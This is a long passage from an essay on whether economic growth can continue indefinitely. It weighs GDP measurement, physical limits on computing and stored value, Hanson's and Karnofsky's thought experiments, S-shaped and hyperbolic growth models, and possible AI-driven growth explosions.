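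The growth in this example isn't simply a statistical mistake. Given their present tastes, people would need extra money to be as content with last year's clothes as with this year's, and GDP captures part of that amount. Nobody has shown that most actual growth is of this kind, but the example weakens the argument from finite matter when "output" means chain-linked GDP. Thousands of years of ordinary annual comparisons could produce a GDP 10⁷⁰ times today's without any atom supporting as much wellbeing as today's whole world economy does. The argument still applies fully to physical production, and to wellbeing if a given amount of matter can support only a limited amount of it.

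New products can also make measured growth too low. The economist Philip Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, imagines an economy that produces only food, with output rising by 5% a year. Someone then invents the string quartet, and the number of performances rises by 1% a year. People already have plenty of food, so they gradually shift their spending to music, and real GDP growth falls from 5% towards 1%. Everyone has as much food as before, and music as well, yet real GDP eventually ends up lower than if nobody had invented the quartet. If the quartets later disbanded, leaving people with only food, real GDP would fall even further.

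The same arithmetic applies to anything in fixed supply that takes a growing share of spending. Besides natural resources, Trammell lists beaches, historical artefacts and human contact. His personal estimate, which doesn't come from a model, is about a one in three chance that something of this kind permanently holds back GDP before its growth rate has risen more than tenfold. Some of these limits would apply only to GDP. For example, a ban on renting out beaches would make people worse off, but it could raise measured growth by removing a product whose quantity can't increase.

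Murphy and the economist had a similar disagreement at their dinner. The economist argued that chefs would keep inventing better desserts without using more energy or ingredients. At the end of his account, Murphy concedes that life could keep improving while energy use and GDP stayed constant, but he calls this development rather than growth, and doubts that it could continue at 2% a year. But real GDP includes improvements in quality, at least in principle, so if buyers valued the better desserts more highly, statisticians should count them as growth. That leaves a disagreement about how fast such improvements can continue, which the price of energy can't settle.

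Trammell and the economist Chad Jones have looked for a measure of wellbeing that doesn't rely on real GDP. In *When GDP Misleads* (2026), a set of preliminary slides, they assume that the benefit from any one product is bounded but that new products raise the total possible benefit. For example, Nathan Rothschild, one of the richest people of the 19th century, died of an infection in 1836, and no quantity of the goods then on sale could have done what an antibiotic does now.

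Their method uses the value of a statistical life, which is the rate at which people trade money for a lower risk of death. Since death costs people all their future wellbeing, what they will pay to avoid it reflects how much they value that future. What they will pay also depends on how much an extra dollar matters to them, which Trammell and Jones infer from interest rates. The growth rate of lifetime wellbeing is then

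**growth in the value of a statistical life + rate of impatience − interest rate.**

For the United States from 1940 to 2024, this gives 6.0% + 1% − 4.7% = 2.3% a year, or about a sevenfold rise. A conventional calculation, which assumes that people benefit less and less from extra consumption, gives only a doubling. Trammell and Jones attribute the difference to new and better products.

The result is fragile. Adding one percentage point to the interest rate cuts the rise from sevenfold to threefold, and the same method implies that wellbeing has fallen by 0.5% a year since 1980. The result supports the idea that new products have raised wellbeing more than larger quantities of old ones could have, but 84 years of data can't show whether future products will keep doing so.

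## Computation, virtual goods and the value an atom can carry

If growth on a fixed supply of energy depends on new products, the most promising ones may be virtual, such as convincing simulated worlds. Caplan based his objection to Hanson on this possibility, writing on Econlib (2009) that "Economics is about value, not matter" and asking why growth of 1% or even 10% a year could not continue for ever in simulations. Each person could rule a simulated universe, which is impossible in the real one.

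But simulations run on computers, which need matter and energy. Caplan anticipated this objection and answered that few people would care whether a simulated world was accurate at the microscopic level. Leaving out that detail reduces the computing needed to simulate the world, but the world has value only if someone experiences it, and that person's mind needs matter and energy whether it is a brain or a program. One of Caplan's readers added that, on a computer of fixed size, running more minds means giving each one a less rich world.

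Physics limits how much computing a given amount of matter can do, but it is much harder to say whether anything limits what that computing can be worth.

### Physical limits on computing

Computers erase information all the time. An AND gate takes in two bits, each a 0 or a 1, and gives out one. It outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that the lost information ends up as heat. Erasing one bit at temperature T releases at least

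**kT ln 2** joules,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38×10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature this is about 3×10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule pays for about 3×10²⁰ erasures.

Landauer's limit does not apply to operations that lose no information. The physicist Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that a NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, is one such operation and need not release any heat. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could do every calculation with reversible operations like this. It would still make errors, and erasing each wrong bit would take at least kT ln 2 of energy. The limit therefore holds for computers of today's design, but a reversible computer could use less energy per operation.

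Memory has a limit of its own, named after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein. A region of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most

**2πRE / (ħc ln 2)** bits,

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. Sandberg and Manheim put this Bekenstein bound at about 10¹⁰⁶ bits for the Milky Way and 10¹²² for the reachable universe. Storing one bit in every atom would use very little of that capacity, since the galaxy's ordinary matter would then hold only about 10⁶⁷ bits.

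Energy also limits how fast a computer can run. In quantum mechanics, a system with energy E can switch between distinguishable states at most 2E/πħ times a second. Lloyd applied this rule to an "ultimate laptop", a one-kilogram computer with a volume of one litre. If it could use all the energy in its mass, it would perform about 5×10⁵⁰ operations a second on 2×10³¹ bits. Dividing the work among more processors would not raise the total, because each would have less energy and run more slowly.

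Nobody is likely to build such a computer. Its memory would be a plasma at about 600 million degrees, which Lloyd compares to "a little piece of the Big Bang". It could tolerate at most one error in ten billion operations, and even then it would give off about 4×10²⁶ watts of heat, as much as the Sun. Ordinary matter is a more realistic basis for a computer. Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of it could store a bit on each of about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei and perform 10¹⁵ operations a second on each bit, for a total of 10⁴⁰ operations a second.

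### How many simulated people a galaxy could hold

These limits settle part of the dispute. Hanson's example of 10,000 years of growth required the equivalent of 10²¹⁰ people at today's average income. The Milky Way can hold about 10¹⁰⁶ bits, so there would be 10¹⁰⁴ people for every bit, too many for any improvement in simulation to accommodate.

Karnofsky's benchmark of one world economy per atom is less extreme, and checking it requires an estimate of how much computing a mind needs. In the Forethought research note *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ operations. Spread over 30 years, that is about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If all the galaxy's ordinary matter ran at the speed of the ultimate laptop, it could simulate about 10⁷⁷ people, or 10⁶⁷ times today's population.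 An economy that grew only by adding such people would reach that limit after about 7,800 years at 2% a year, or 1,600 years at 10%.

The first of these dates is only about 350 years earlier than the one from Karnofsky's benchmark, and it doesn't depend on anyone's sense of what is absurd. Even if a mind needed a thousand times less computing than this, 2% growth would last only another 349 years. The assumption about the hardware is far too generous, because such hardware would turn every planet and star into plasma.

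Caplan's objection therefore fails if growth means ever more people living as well as people do now. It requires the value of each life, or each computation, to grow without limit.

### How long computing power can keep doubling

Computing power has grown far faster than GDP. Under Moore's law, which began as an observation about the number of transistors on a chip, it doubles every 18 months to two years, or grows by 41–59% a year. At that rate, it would reach even a very distant limit within a few centuries. Lloyd estimated that laptops would reach the physical limits of computation in 250 years, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017).

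The physicists Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, calculated that a civilisation drawing on other galaxies could collect at most about 3.5×10⁶⁷ joules of energy. They imagined machines spreading out at nearly the speed of light, turning the matter they reach into radiation and beaming it home. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, energy from too far away would never arrive, and the rest would arrive weakened.

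The accelerating expansion also gives empty space a minimum temperature of about 3×10⁻³⁰ K, and keeping a computer colder than its surroundings takes energy. Dividing the collected energy by kT ln 2 at that temperature gives 1.35×10¹²⁰ bits, the most the civilisation could ever process at home. If it computed near the matter and sent home only the results, the total would be about a sixth as large, because the distant computers would eventually lose contact.

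Krauss and Starkman conclude that Moore's law cannot continue for more than 600 years, the time it takes to get from a single bit to 10¹²⁰ by doubling every 18 months. If people already process 10³⁰ bits a year, about 450 years of doubling remain. Krauss later put the limit for our own civilisation at less than 400 years, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk. Even that is generous, because it assumes a temperature of 3×10⁻³⁰ K, which the universe will take an immense time to reach. At the present temperature of deep space, 2.7 K, the same energy allows only about 10⁹⁰ erasures, which shortens the remaining time by another 150 years.

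GDP doesn't have to grow as fast as computing, so physics would allow ordinary economic growth to continue long after the 600-year limit on Moore's law, which is an unusually fast trend. If GDP and computing did rise in proportion, a 10⁹⁰-fold increase would take about 10,500 years at 2% a year.

### How much room AI has left

Davidson and colleagues made a similar estimate for AI. They measured progress in effective compute, the amount of computing that would give the same performance with today's software. Doubling the number of chips doubles effective compute, and so does software that needs half as many chips for the same result.

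| Source of improvement | Estimated headroom |
|---|---|
| Software | 10¹³ |
| Chip technology, current approach | 200 |
| Chip technology, up to Landauer's limit | 10⁶ |
| Chip production, using energy captured on Earth | 10⁵ |
| Chip production, using the Sun's whole output | 10¹⁴ |

The software figure of 10¹³ is the least certain. The estimate dates from early 2025 and assumes that GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would take 10²⁹ operations to train. That is 100,000 times the 10²⁴ operations of a human lifetime, so matching the brain's efficiency would give a factor of 10⁵ if each operation were equally useful. The estimate then multiplies this by 10⁴ to 10¹² for improvements on the brain itself, since people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution searches blindly. The result is a range of 10⁹ to 10¹⁷. The figure of 10¹³ is the midpoint of that range on a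 logarithmic scale and is not derived from a law of physics.

The estimate for chips has a firmer basis. Today's chips perform about 10¹³ operations per joule. If, as Davidson and colleagues assumed, a simple low-precision calculation erases about ten bits, Landauer's limit at room temperature allows 3×10¹⁹ calculations per joule, three million times what today's chips achieve. Reversible computing might allow more.

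For chip production, they noted that AI used only 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity and thought that its share could rise a hundredfold. They added a 3,000-fold increase in the energy that people capture from sunlight on Earth, which would supply about 60,000 TW. That is close to the most the planet could withstand, since at 69,000 TW perfectly black collectors would warm it by 12 K. Collecting the Sun's whole output would supply about a billion times more.

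Multiplying the three sources gives a headroom of 10²⁴ with energy from the Earth and 10³³ with all the Sun's energy. Davidson and colleagues call their work a rough research note, and warn that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before these limits. If GDP rose in proportion to effective compute, a headroom of 10³³ would last about 3,800 years at 2% growth and 800 years at 10%. If effective compute rose tenfold every year, the same headroom would last 33 years.

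GDP need not rise in proportion, however. Nobody knows how much more people would pay for the work of an AI system with ten times the effective compute.

### Many possible arrangements, few good ones

Caplan's second reply to Hanson, in Econlib's *Robin's Atoms* (2009), avoids the limit on the number of minds by imagining a universe with one person and one very good virtual reality machine. Whatever this person thinks of happens. If the person finds virtual reality a good substitute for reality, Caplan asks, why not call their standard of living "infinitely greater than ours"?

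Physicists generally believe, though they have not proved, that a region of space has only finitely many distinguishable states. If each state has a finite value, the region's value has a maximum. When he commented on Hanson's post in 2009, Ord pointed out that this does not establish how high the maximum is or how quickly it might rise as the region grows. He also left open whether some arrangement of matter could have infinite value.

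If each of N atoms can be in one of two states, there are 2ᴺ possible arrangements, so each extra atom doubles the number. Three hundred atoms have about 2×10⁹⁰ arrangements, more than even Bartlett's exaggerated count of atoms in the known universe. If value rose in proportion to the number of arrangements, even the slowly growing supply of matter within reach could sustain exponential growth.

The value of a mind's experiences might also grow faster than its size. A digital mind with a million times the computing power of a human brain could conceivably have experiences worth more than those of a million people. We know too little about consciousness to rule this out. The speed of light would still limit how quickly the parts of such a mind could communicate. If a signal had to cross the mind within a tenth of a second, the mind could be at most 30,000 kilometres across, a little over twice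 the diameter of the Earth. A signal would take 100,000 years to cross a mind the size of the galaxy.

A better reply to the idea that value might rise in line with the number of possible arrangements is that having more arrangements matters only if the best ones are better. The number of arrangements doesn't show how much better they are. A pack of 52 cards has about 8×10⁶⁷ possible orders. Adding a second pack with different backs raises that to about 10¹⁶⁶, but no card player would find the best order of the 104 cards 10⁹⁸ times more valuable than the best order of the 52. Most arrangements of atoms are also worthless jumbles, as a commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, observed.

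The economist Chad Jones (2023), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, proved a theorem that makes this precise. Treat the value of each arrangement as a random draw. The best of a large number of draws depends on how many there are and on the "tail" of the distribution, which describes how quickly better results become rarer. Suppose the chance that a draw exceeds x falls exponentially as x rises. The best of K draws is then roughly proportional to ln K. With K = 2ᴺ arrangements,

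ln K = N × ln 2,

so the best arrangement of twice as many atoms is only about twice as good. The logarithm cancels the exponential, and value per atom stays constant.

| How quickly better arrangements become rarer | How the best value grows with the number of atoms, N |
|---|---|
| No arrangement exceeds a fixed value | It levels off |
| As in a bell curve | √N |
| Exponentially | N |
| As a power law, with probability x⁻ᵃ | 2^(N/a) |

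The explosion persists only in the last row. Nobody has measured which row describes the value of arrangements of matter, so Ord's point remains possible. But his point requires extremely good arrangements to be fairly common, which is a much stronger assumption than that many arrangements exist.

Even then, someone would have to find these arrangements. If testing one takes at least one bit of processing, Krauss and Starkman's limit allows no more than about 10¹²⁰ tests, enough to try every arrangement of only about 400 two-state atoms. Under a power law with a = 2, the best of 10¹²⁰ draws would be about 10⁶⁰ times as valuable as an ordinary one, and 2% growth would reach that level in 7,000 years. But people don't search blindly. A chemist can reject whole families of molecules without making any of them, so good theories could lead to arrangements that trial and error would never reach.

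### Ideas that combine without limit

Economists make a more familiar version of this argument about combinations of ideas. Paul Romer writes in Econlib's *Compound Rates of Growth* that every generation has underestimated how many ideas remain to be found, because possibilities "do not merely add up; they multiply". His examples include small improvements, such as a coffee-cup lid that fits cups of every size, so a shop need not stock several kinds. Martin Weitzman also emphasised combinations in the 1990s. Jones notes in slides on the same research that the ingredients of a child's chemistry set can be combined in more ways than there are atoms in the universe.

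Romer's argument is a good reason to distrust forecasts that inventors are about to run out of ideas. It doesn't show that growth can continue forever, because most mixtures from a chemistry set are useless and we can't infer the value of the best recipe from the number of recipes alone. Jones shows that combining ideas can produce exponential growth even when the distribution of their values has a thin tail, meaning that very good ideas are very rare. But if that tail is exponential, the value of the best recipe rises only in proportion to the number of ingredients, so income grows by a constant percentage only while the number of ingredients does too.

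That number need not be a count of physical substances, because ideas can be ingredients for further ideas. But people or machines have to store ideas somewhere. If each took up a single bit, the Milky Way could hold about 10¹⁰⁶ of them. If the number of ideas started at one and grew 2% a year, it would reach that limit in about 12,300 years.

### Hanson's test by gambles

In *Limits To Growth*, Hanson considered whether a few people could become unimaginably rich if a galaxy can't hold enough people. To judge how much such wealth would mean, he defined a standard of living 10¹⁴⁰ times subsistence as one at which 10⁻¹⁴⁰ of a person's income would buy a subsistence life. He then asked what risks someone would take to reach that standard of living.

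Suppose a person living at subsistence can either move for certain to today's world average income, which Hanson puts at 20 times subsistence, or take a gamble. Winning the gamble gives them 10¹⁴⁰ times subsistence, and losing leaves them at subsistence. Hanson assumed that the benefit of income rises with its square root, so a hundred times the income is worth ten times as much. The certain offer is then worth √20, or about 4.5, and the prize is worth 10⁷⁰. Under that assumption, the person should prefer the gamble even if the chance of winning is 1 in 10⁶⁹, the same as rolling 69 ten-sided dice and getting a 1 on every die.

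Hanson thinks no human experience could justify those odds. Being "emperor of an infinite universe" would be fun, he writes, "but not that fun". He also repeated the calculation for a more cautious person, for whom the benefit rises with the fourth root of income, and got 35 dice. The correct figure is 34, which is almost as implausible.

Other assumptions about risk change the result completely, however.

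| Benefit of an income x times subsistence | Smallest chance of winning worth taking |
|---|---|
| Square root of x | 1 in 3×10⁶⁹ |
| Fourth root of x | 1 in 9×10³⁴ |
| Natural logarithm of x | 1 in 108 |
| 1 − 1/x | 19 in 20 |

Economists often use the logarithm, under which every doubling of income brings the same benefit. A person with those preferences would want a chance of at least 1 in 108, which is not unusual. In the last row, the benefit can never exceed 1, and the certain offer already provides 95% of that maximum. Hanson's test therefore shows that an income 10¹⁴⁰ times subsistence would be fantastically good only for people who benefit from extra money much more than the logarithm implies. It doesn't show that such an income is impossible.

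But if wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, a constant rate of income growth would add the same amount to wellbeing each year, so wellbeing still wouldn't grow exponentially. After a 10¹⁴⁰-fold rise in income, a person's benefit above subsistence would be only about 108 times that of someone on today's average income.

Hanson's method works much better against Caplan's claim of an infinite standard of living. Hanson asked whether the person in the machine would give up half their income for an arbitrarily small chance of playing god, or to play god for an arbitrarily small fraction of their life. Someone who would refuse once the chance or fraction became small enough doesn't value the experience infinitely.

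The version with time also avoids the question of attitudes to risk. A person who would trade an ordinary 80-year life for one second as a god values that second about 2.5 billion times as much as an ordinary one. For a ratio of 10¹⁴⁰, they would have to make the same trade for about 10⁻¹³¹ seconds as a god. Known physics breaks down below about 5×10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, and a human brain needs far longer than that to experience anything.

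Sandberg and Manheim argue that in a finite world, finite numbers can represent the preferences even of someone who considers some things infinitely better than others. The Milky Way has enough mass for about 6×10⁴⁵ blueberries. If someone would always choose one banana over any number of blueberries, valuing a banana at 10⁴⁶ blueberries predicts every choice they could face.

Sandberg and Manheim also tried to limit how small a probability can matter. They argue that people should ignore an outcome if no possible evidence could convince them it had happened. Evidence is physical, so the amount of it is finite. They generously put the limit at odds of about e^(10¹²³) to 1. This may show that value is finite, but it barely limits growth. At 2% a year, the economy would take about 5×10¹²⁴ years to grow by that factor. A useful date for the end of growth would require a much lower ceiling, which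 their argument doesn't provide.

### An experience worth more than the world economy

Karnofsky wrote his follow-up essay for readers who thought quality of life could keep rising without more resources. He accepted that a future economy might pass his benchmark without fitting a world economy into each atom. For example, people might discover an experience or drug that the market valued at 10⁸⁵ dollars, about 10⁷¹ times what the world now produces in a year. One person enjoying it would be enough, and a human body contains only about 10²⁸ atoms.

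To convey how good the experience would have to be, he imagined someone who cares only about the average outcome of a gamble. This person would accept almost certain death for a 1 in 10⁷¹ chance of the experience. If there were one such person for every atom in the galaxy and all took the gamble, there would be about a 90% chance that they all died.

*This Can Go On, Pt. 2*, a reply on the Progress Forum, objects that happiness doesn't rise in proportion to GDP. Income per person in the United States is more than twice that in Greece, but few Greeks would play Russian roulette with half the chambers loaded to move there. The reply puts average income in the Roman Empire at a fiftieth of the modern American level but guesses that American life is only about five times better. It adds that people fear death for its own sake, so they would refuse many gambles that look good on average.

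The objection to the gamble succeeds, and Karnofsky himself had called the assumption about risk "iffy". Whether the objection about happiness succeeds depends on what is growing. Karnofsky defined 2% growth as a 2% annual increase in whatever is valuable about the world's output. On that definition, the experience would have to be worth 10⁷¹ times as much as everything people now produce in a year. The requirement doesn't apply to official GDP, which Horii showed can grow without a matching rise in wellbeing.

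The reply also warns against relying on intuition about atoms. A single hydrogen atom could in theory store four million bits, far more than most people would guess, and an ancient Egyptian would have struggled to believe that each person could one day produce 150 times as much. These are fair warnings, but underestimates of that size hardly change when growth would have to end. At 2% a year, growth by a factor of four million takes 770 years, and growth by a factor of 150 takes about 250. Karnofsky's perfect year, in which every second is as good as the best of someone's life, would not let growth continue for long either. If every atom in the galaxy became a person living through such a year, and 2% growth then continued for 1,200 years, each of those people would need a year 20 billion times better.

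Value can have a limit without a universal constant for the most value an atom can provide, just as there is a largest number of oranges that fit in a crate even though no constant of nature specifies it. So it is a mistake to argue, as the reply also does, that a limit on value would be strange because it would require such a constant.

### Minds with different preferences

All these tests rely on the preferences of people as they are now. Hanson concedes that someone might design creatures with the extreme preferences that humans lack. An engineer could write a program that accepts any gamble, however poor the odds, for a chance to see a larger number on a counter. But Sandberg and Manheim point out that doubling all the values a person assigns to outcomes changes none of that person's choices. The program's choices therefore can't show that it gains more from the counter than a human gains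 from a good meal. Physics can't determine whether its satisfaction is 10¹⁴⁰ times greater, because that depends on a judgement about how to compare different minds.

Physics still limits the minds that experience value. A commenter on Overcoming Bias pointed out that something inside a region has to experience whatever value the region contains. A more complex mind might appreciate more, but it would also use space and energy. A complex enough mind would fill the whole region and have almost nothing to appreciate except itself.

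Karnofsky doubts that even a very high ceiling on value would lead to thousands of years of steady growth. He thinks the most likely way to create such value is to discover the principles behind what people care about and how to arrange matter to provide it. A civilisation that understood those principles would probably apply them quickly, especially if its members were digital people who could do centuries of work in a year. It would soon come close to the best possible arrangement, and growth would slow because few improvements remained.

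## How growth could end

A ceiling on output limits the total amount of growth, but people could use up that total quickly or slowly.

### A limit on the sum of growth rates

Let γ(t) be the continuous growth rate at time t, which equals ln(1+g) when output grows by a fraction g in a year. Growth of 2% a year corresponds to a γ of 0.0198, and growth of 10% to 0.0953. Adding up γ over any period gives the natural logarithm of the factor by which output has grown. If output can never exceed H times its present level, then for every future date T

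**∫₀ᵀ γ(t) dt ≤ ln H.**

For a headroom H of a million, ln H is 13.8. For a headroom of 10⁷⁰, equivalent to one present-day world economy on each of 10⁷⁰ atoms, it is 161. A year of 2% growth takes 0.0198 from this total and a year of 10% growth takes 0.0953, so a century of 10% growth uses as much of it as 481 years of 2% growth. A year in which output shrinks adds some back.

Dividing by T shows that average growth up to date T cannot exceed (ln H)/T. Even with a headroom of 10⁷⁰, growth over the next million years can average at most 0.016% a year, and this maximum falls towards zero over longer periods. Growth in a particular year can still be high. For example, an economy could in principle shrink and recover for ever, growing by 10% a year in each recovery, as long as the declines cancelled out the gains.

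The average growth rate falls towards zero even if the ceiling rises as people spread through space. If the headroom grows with the cube of time, ln H rises by only about 2.1 each time the period doubles.

### How late a slowdown can become visible

The best-known path to a ceiling is the logistic curve, which is shaped like an S. Its growth rate is

**γ = r × (1 − Y/K),**

where K is the ceiling and r is the growth rate when output is far below it. The table shows an economy that starts with 10% growth and a millionfold headroom.

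| Year | Output as a share of the ceiling | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 10% |
| 97 | 1% | 9.9% |
| 122 | 10% | 9.0% |
| 145 | 50% | 4.9% |
| 168 | 90% | 1.0% |
| 193 | 99% | 0.1% |

The growth rate takes 111 years to fall by just 0.4 percentage points, the difference between world growth in 2025 and the IMF's forecast for 2026. It later drops from 9% to 1% in only 46 years. A ceiling a thousand times higher would delay the slowdown by 72 years but would not make it more gradual.

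On other curves, growth slows much earlier. On a Gompertz curve, which biologists use to describe tumour growth, the growth rate is proportional to the number of doublings left before the ceiling. With the same starting rate and headroom, growth would fall to 9.3% after ten years. Steady growth is weak evidence that a ceiling is far away, because the economy could be on a logistic curve.

Growth can also slow down when there is no ceiling, as it does at the rate 3/t once settlers' ships reach the speed of light. Something similar happens if ideas become harder to find. Suppose that output is proportional to technology, that the number of researchers is constant, and that each 1% improvement in technology raises the effort needed for the next one by β%. Then growth falls as

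**γ = γ₀ / (1 + βγ₀t),**

where γ₀ is the starting rate.

| Path, starting at 10% growth | Years until 5% | Years until 1% | Years until 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, millionfold headroom | 144 | 168 | 193 |
| Gompertz, millionfold headroom | 97 | 328 | 661 |
| Settlers' ships have just reached light speed | 30 | 270 | 2,970 |
| Ideas become harder to find, β = 1 | 10 | 90 | 990 |

With β at 2.5, the median estimate in Malani and Abbot's work, the waits in the last row shrink to 4, 36 and 396 years. More researchers can offset this, but at that β, research effort would have to grow by 5% a year to keep technology improving by 2% a year. According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, exponential growth in the most plausible models requires an exponentially growing population, which forecasters do not expect.

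An economy may also grow past the level it can sustain and then shrink. Suppose people depend on a stock of 1,000 units of a resource, which regrows by 20 units a year. They use 10 units in the first year and 10% more each year after that. Use overtakes regrowth in the ninth year, but nobody runs short for another two decades. In the 29th year people use 144 units, about seven times the regrowth. The stock runs out the following year, and after that they have only 20 units a year, 86% less than they used at the peak.

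### Stagnation, explosion or collapse

Karnofsky describes three ways that growth of a few percent a year could end. In stagnation, the economy approaches its maximum size and people argue over how to divide a fixed total. In an explosion, a technology that can do the work of human minds, such as advanced AI, speeds up growth until it reaches a limit. In a collapse, a catastrophe kills everyone or destroys so much that growth never returns to today's level.

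He doubts that stagnation will come first, because growth has accelerated over most of history. An explosion would have to be short. If output doubled every year, it would reach one present-day world economy per atom in the galaxy in about 230 years. If it doubled every month, that would take less than 20 years. After that, the economy would have to stagnate or shrink.

Karnofsky also points to technology to support his view that the present is unusual. In Isaac Asimov's chronology of science and discovery, 553 of the 654 pages cover the years after 1500, though Karnofsky concedes that such books may favour the recent past.

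The present can be unusual without a dramatic change being near. If the growth rate started at 2% a year and halved every 500 years, output would level off at about 1.6 million times today's, and no generation would notice a break. Karnofsky expects something more dramatic because growth accelerated in the past, a claim that needs separate evidence.

### A curve that reaches infinity

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, studied that acceleration for Open Philanthropy, using estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In 1990 dollars, four million people produced perhaps $400 each at the start of that period, and total output was about $74 trillion at the end. On average, the economy has grown faster as it has become larger.

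Extrapolating such a trend gives infinite output in a finite time, which is impossible. Suppose the growth rate is proportional to output and starts at 2% a year. Output first doubles after 25 years. The growth rate has then doubled too, so the second doubling takes 12.5 years, the third 6.25, and so on. These doubling times add up to 50 years, at which point output would be infinite.

Roodman's model adds random shocks to a curve of this kind. When he fits it to the historical data, the median date of infinite output is 2047, give or take 16 years, and the odds that output never becomes infinite are about 1 in 10⁶⁹. Those odds assume that the model is correct, and Roodman does not believe that output will become infinite.

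Such a model must fail near any ceiling, because its output becomes infinite within a finite time. It also contains almost no information about where the ceiling is. In the 50-year example, a ceiling a thousand times higher than today's output would interrupt the path 18 days before output became infinite, and a ceiling a million times higher would interrupt it 26 minutes before. Until the lower ceiling was reached, the path would look the same in both cases. In Roodman's own extrapolation, output reaches $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046 and $1.9 quintillion 11 months later. Hein and Rudelle's highest ceiling for an economy on Earth, about 7,000 times the output of 2017, lies between those two figures.

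Roodman interprets the infinity as a sign that the model leaves out something that becomes important when growth is very fast. Two omissions are the time people need to adopt inventions and natural resources. When he added a resource that sunlight slowly replenishes and production uses up, output took off, exhausted the resource and crashed. He hopes this is unrealistic, since the model doesn't allow for people changing their behaviour when they see a shortage coming.

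The mechanism behind the acceleration still holds. Roodman illustrates it with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. Doubling the first three inputs doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again. If each generation's output adds the same number of units to every input, the inputs grow from 1 to 2, 6 and 42 units, while output grows from 1 to 4, 36 and 1,764. The acceleration continues as long as more output brings more of every input.

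That condition stopped holding for labour when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that this is why income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for the past 150 years, after 10,000 years of accelerating growth. If more output again led to more workers, growth could accelerate again, and Roodman considers AI the most plausible way for this to happen. We can therefore learn something from his model about an economy far below its ceiling in which the old feedback has returned, but the model's fit to past data can't show whether that feedback will return.

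Recent growth is evidence against the dates in the extrapolation. To follow the curve, output would have to grow by an average of 11% a year from 2019 to 2037, and world growth is still about 3%. Roodman also found that the economy grew faster in the 19th century than his model predicted, and more slowly after 1990. In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues made a similar extrapolation of world population, apparently as a joke. Their curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, but the population's growth rate peaked in 1968.

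### Whether a ceiling makes an explosion less likely

In a 2017 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, the writer Magnus Vinding argues that growth must fall to nearly zero soon on a cosmic timescale, and that civilisation might then last for more than a trillion years. In that case, there would be almost no growth for nearly all of its history.

Vinding thinks the growth rate may already have peaked. By his figures, the world economy grew by about 6% a year around 1965 and by roughly half that rate three doublings later. Earlier in history, three doublings normally raised the growth rate. His 2017 essay considers a simple model in which growth rates fall after 1965 in a mirror image of their earlier rise, reaching 1.8% in 2037, 1% in 2082 and 0.13% in 2992. In this model, the economy adds roughly $3 trillion every year from about 2082 onwards.

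In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, Vinding argues mainly from slowing innovation, the approaching end of Moore's law and the limited room for improvement in many machines. He also makes the fair criticism that growth since 1980 has been consistently lower than Roodman's model predicts. His claim that the largest AI training runs had stopped growing rapidly after 2018 has turned out to be wrong, since developers have since trained far larger models.

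A distant ceiling adds little to this case. Growth would be near zero for almost all of a trillion-year history, whether or not there was an explosion near the beginning, so near-zero growth in the far future isn't evidence for or against an explosion. Such a long period of near-zero growth would matter if we knew nothing about which part of history we lived in, but we know that we live in a period of rapid growth.

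Vinding himself does not rule out this path. He cites Hanson, who extrapolated from earlier jumps in the growth rate to forecast another within about 70 years, after which the economy would double every 7 to 16 days. At one doubling every 15 days, the 10²⁰⁰-fold growth in Hanson's thought experiment would take 27 years instead of 10,000. The explosion would bring growth to its limits within a century or two.

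A low ceiling, however, would leave little room for explosive growth. Hein and Rudelle put the headroom at 14 for an economy with strong climate policy and no new energy source. Growth of 30% a year could last only ten years with that headroom, compared with about 610 years with a headroom of 10⁷⁰.

Slower population growth and harder research are more likely causes of the slowdown since 1965 than the approach of such a low ceiling. If the economy were on a logistic curve, a halving of the growth rate over three doublings of output would mean that output was already more than half its maximum. On a Gompertz curve, output could rise only another eightfold. The waste-heat limit, by contrast, would let energy use alone rise about 600-fold.

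*Explosive growth from AI automation* concludes that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence is unwarranted. Its main open questions are how strictly governments would regulate AI, whether physical bottlenecks would slow production, how much superhuman abilities would be worth and how quickly automation would proceed. These questions are separate from the long-run limit set by the number of atoms in the galaxy.

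### Whether incomes would return to subsistence

Hanson also considers how people would live after growth slowed. In *Limits To Growth*, he argues that within a million years the economy must grow more slowly than the population could. In *Future Fertility*, he adds that natural selection will eventually make the population grow as fast as it can.

1. In the long run, the economy takes more than a century to double.
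2. People differ in how many children they want, and children tend to inherit these preferences through genes or culture.
3. Enough people remain free to choose how many children to have and pay close to the real cost of raising them, and no central authority stops them.

Families that want many children then become an ever larger share of the population, until a substantial part of it is doubling at least once a century. Income per person falls until people can't afford to have more children.

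Selection can work quickly on this timescale. If one person in a thousand belongs to a group that doubles every century while the rest of the population stays the same size, the group makes up half the population after a thousand years. If the whole population then doubled every century while output grew by 0.1% a year, average income would fall to subsistence in about 500 years, assuming it started at 20 times subsistence, which is Hanson's estimate for today.

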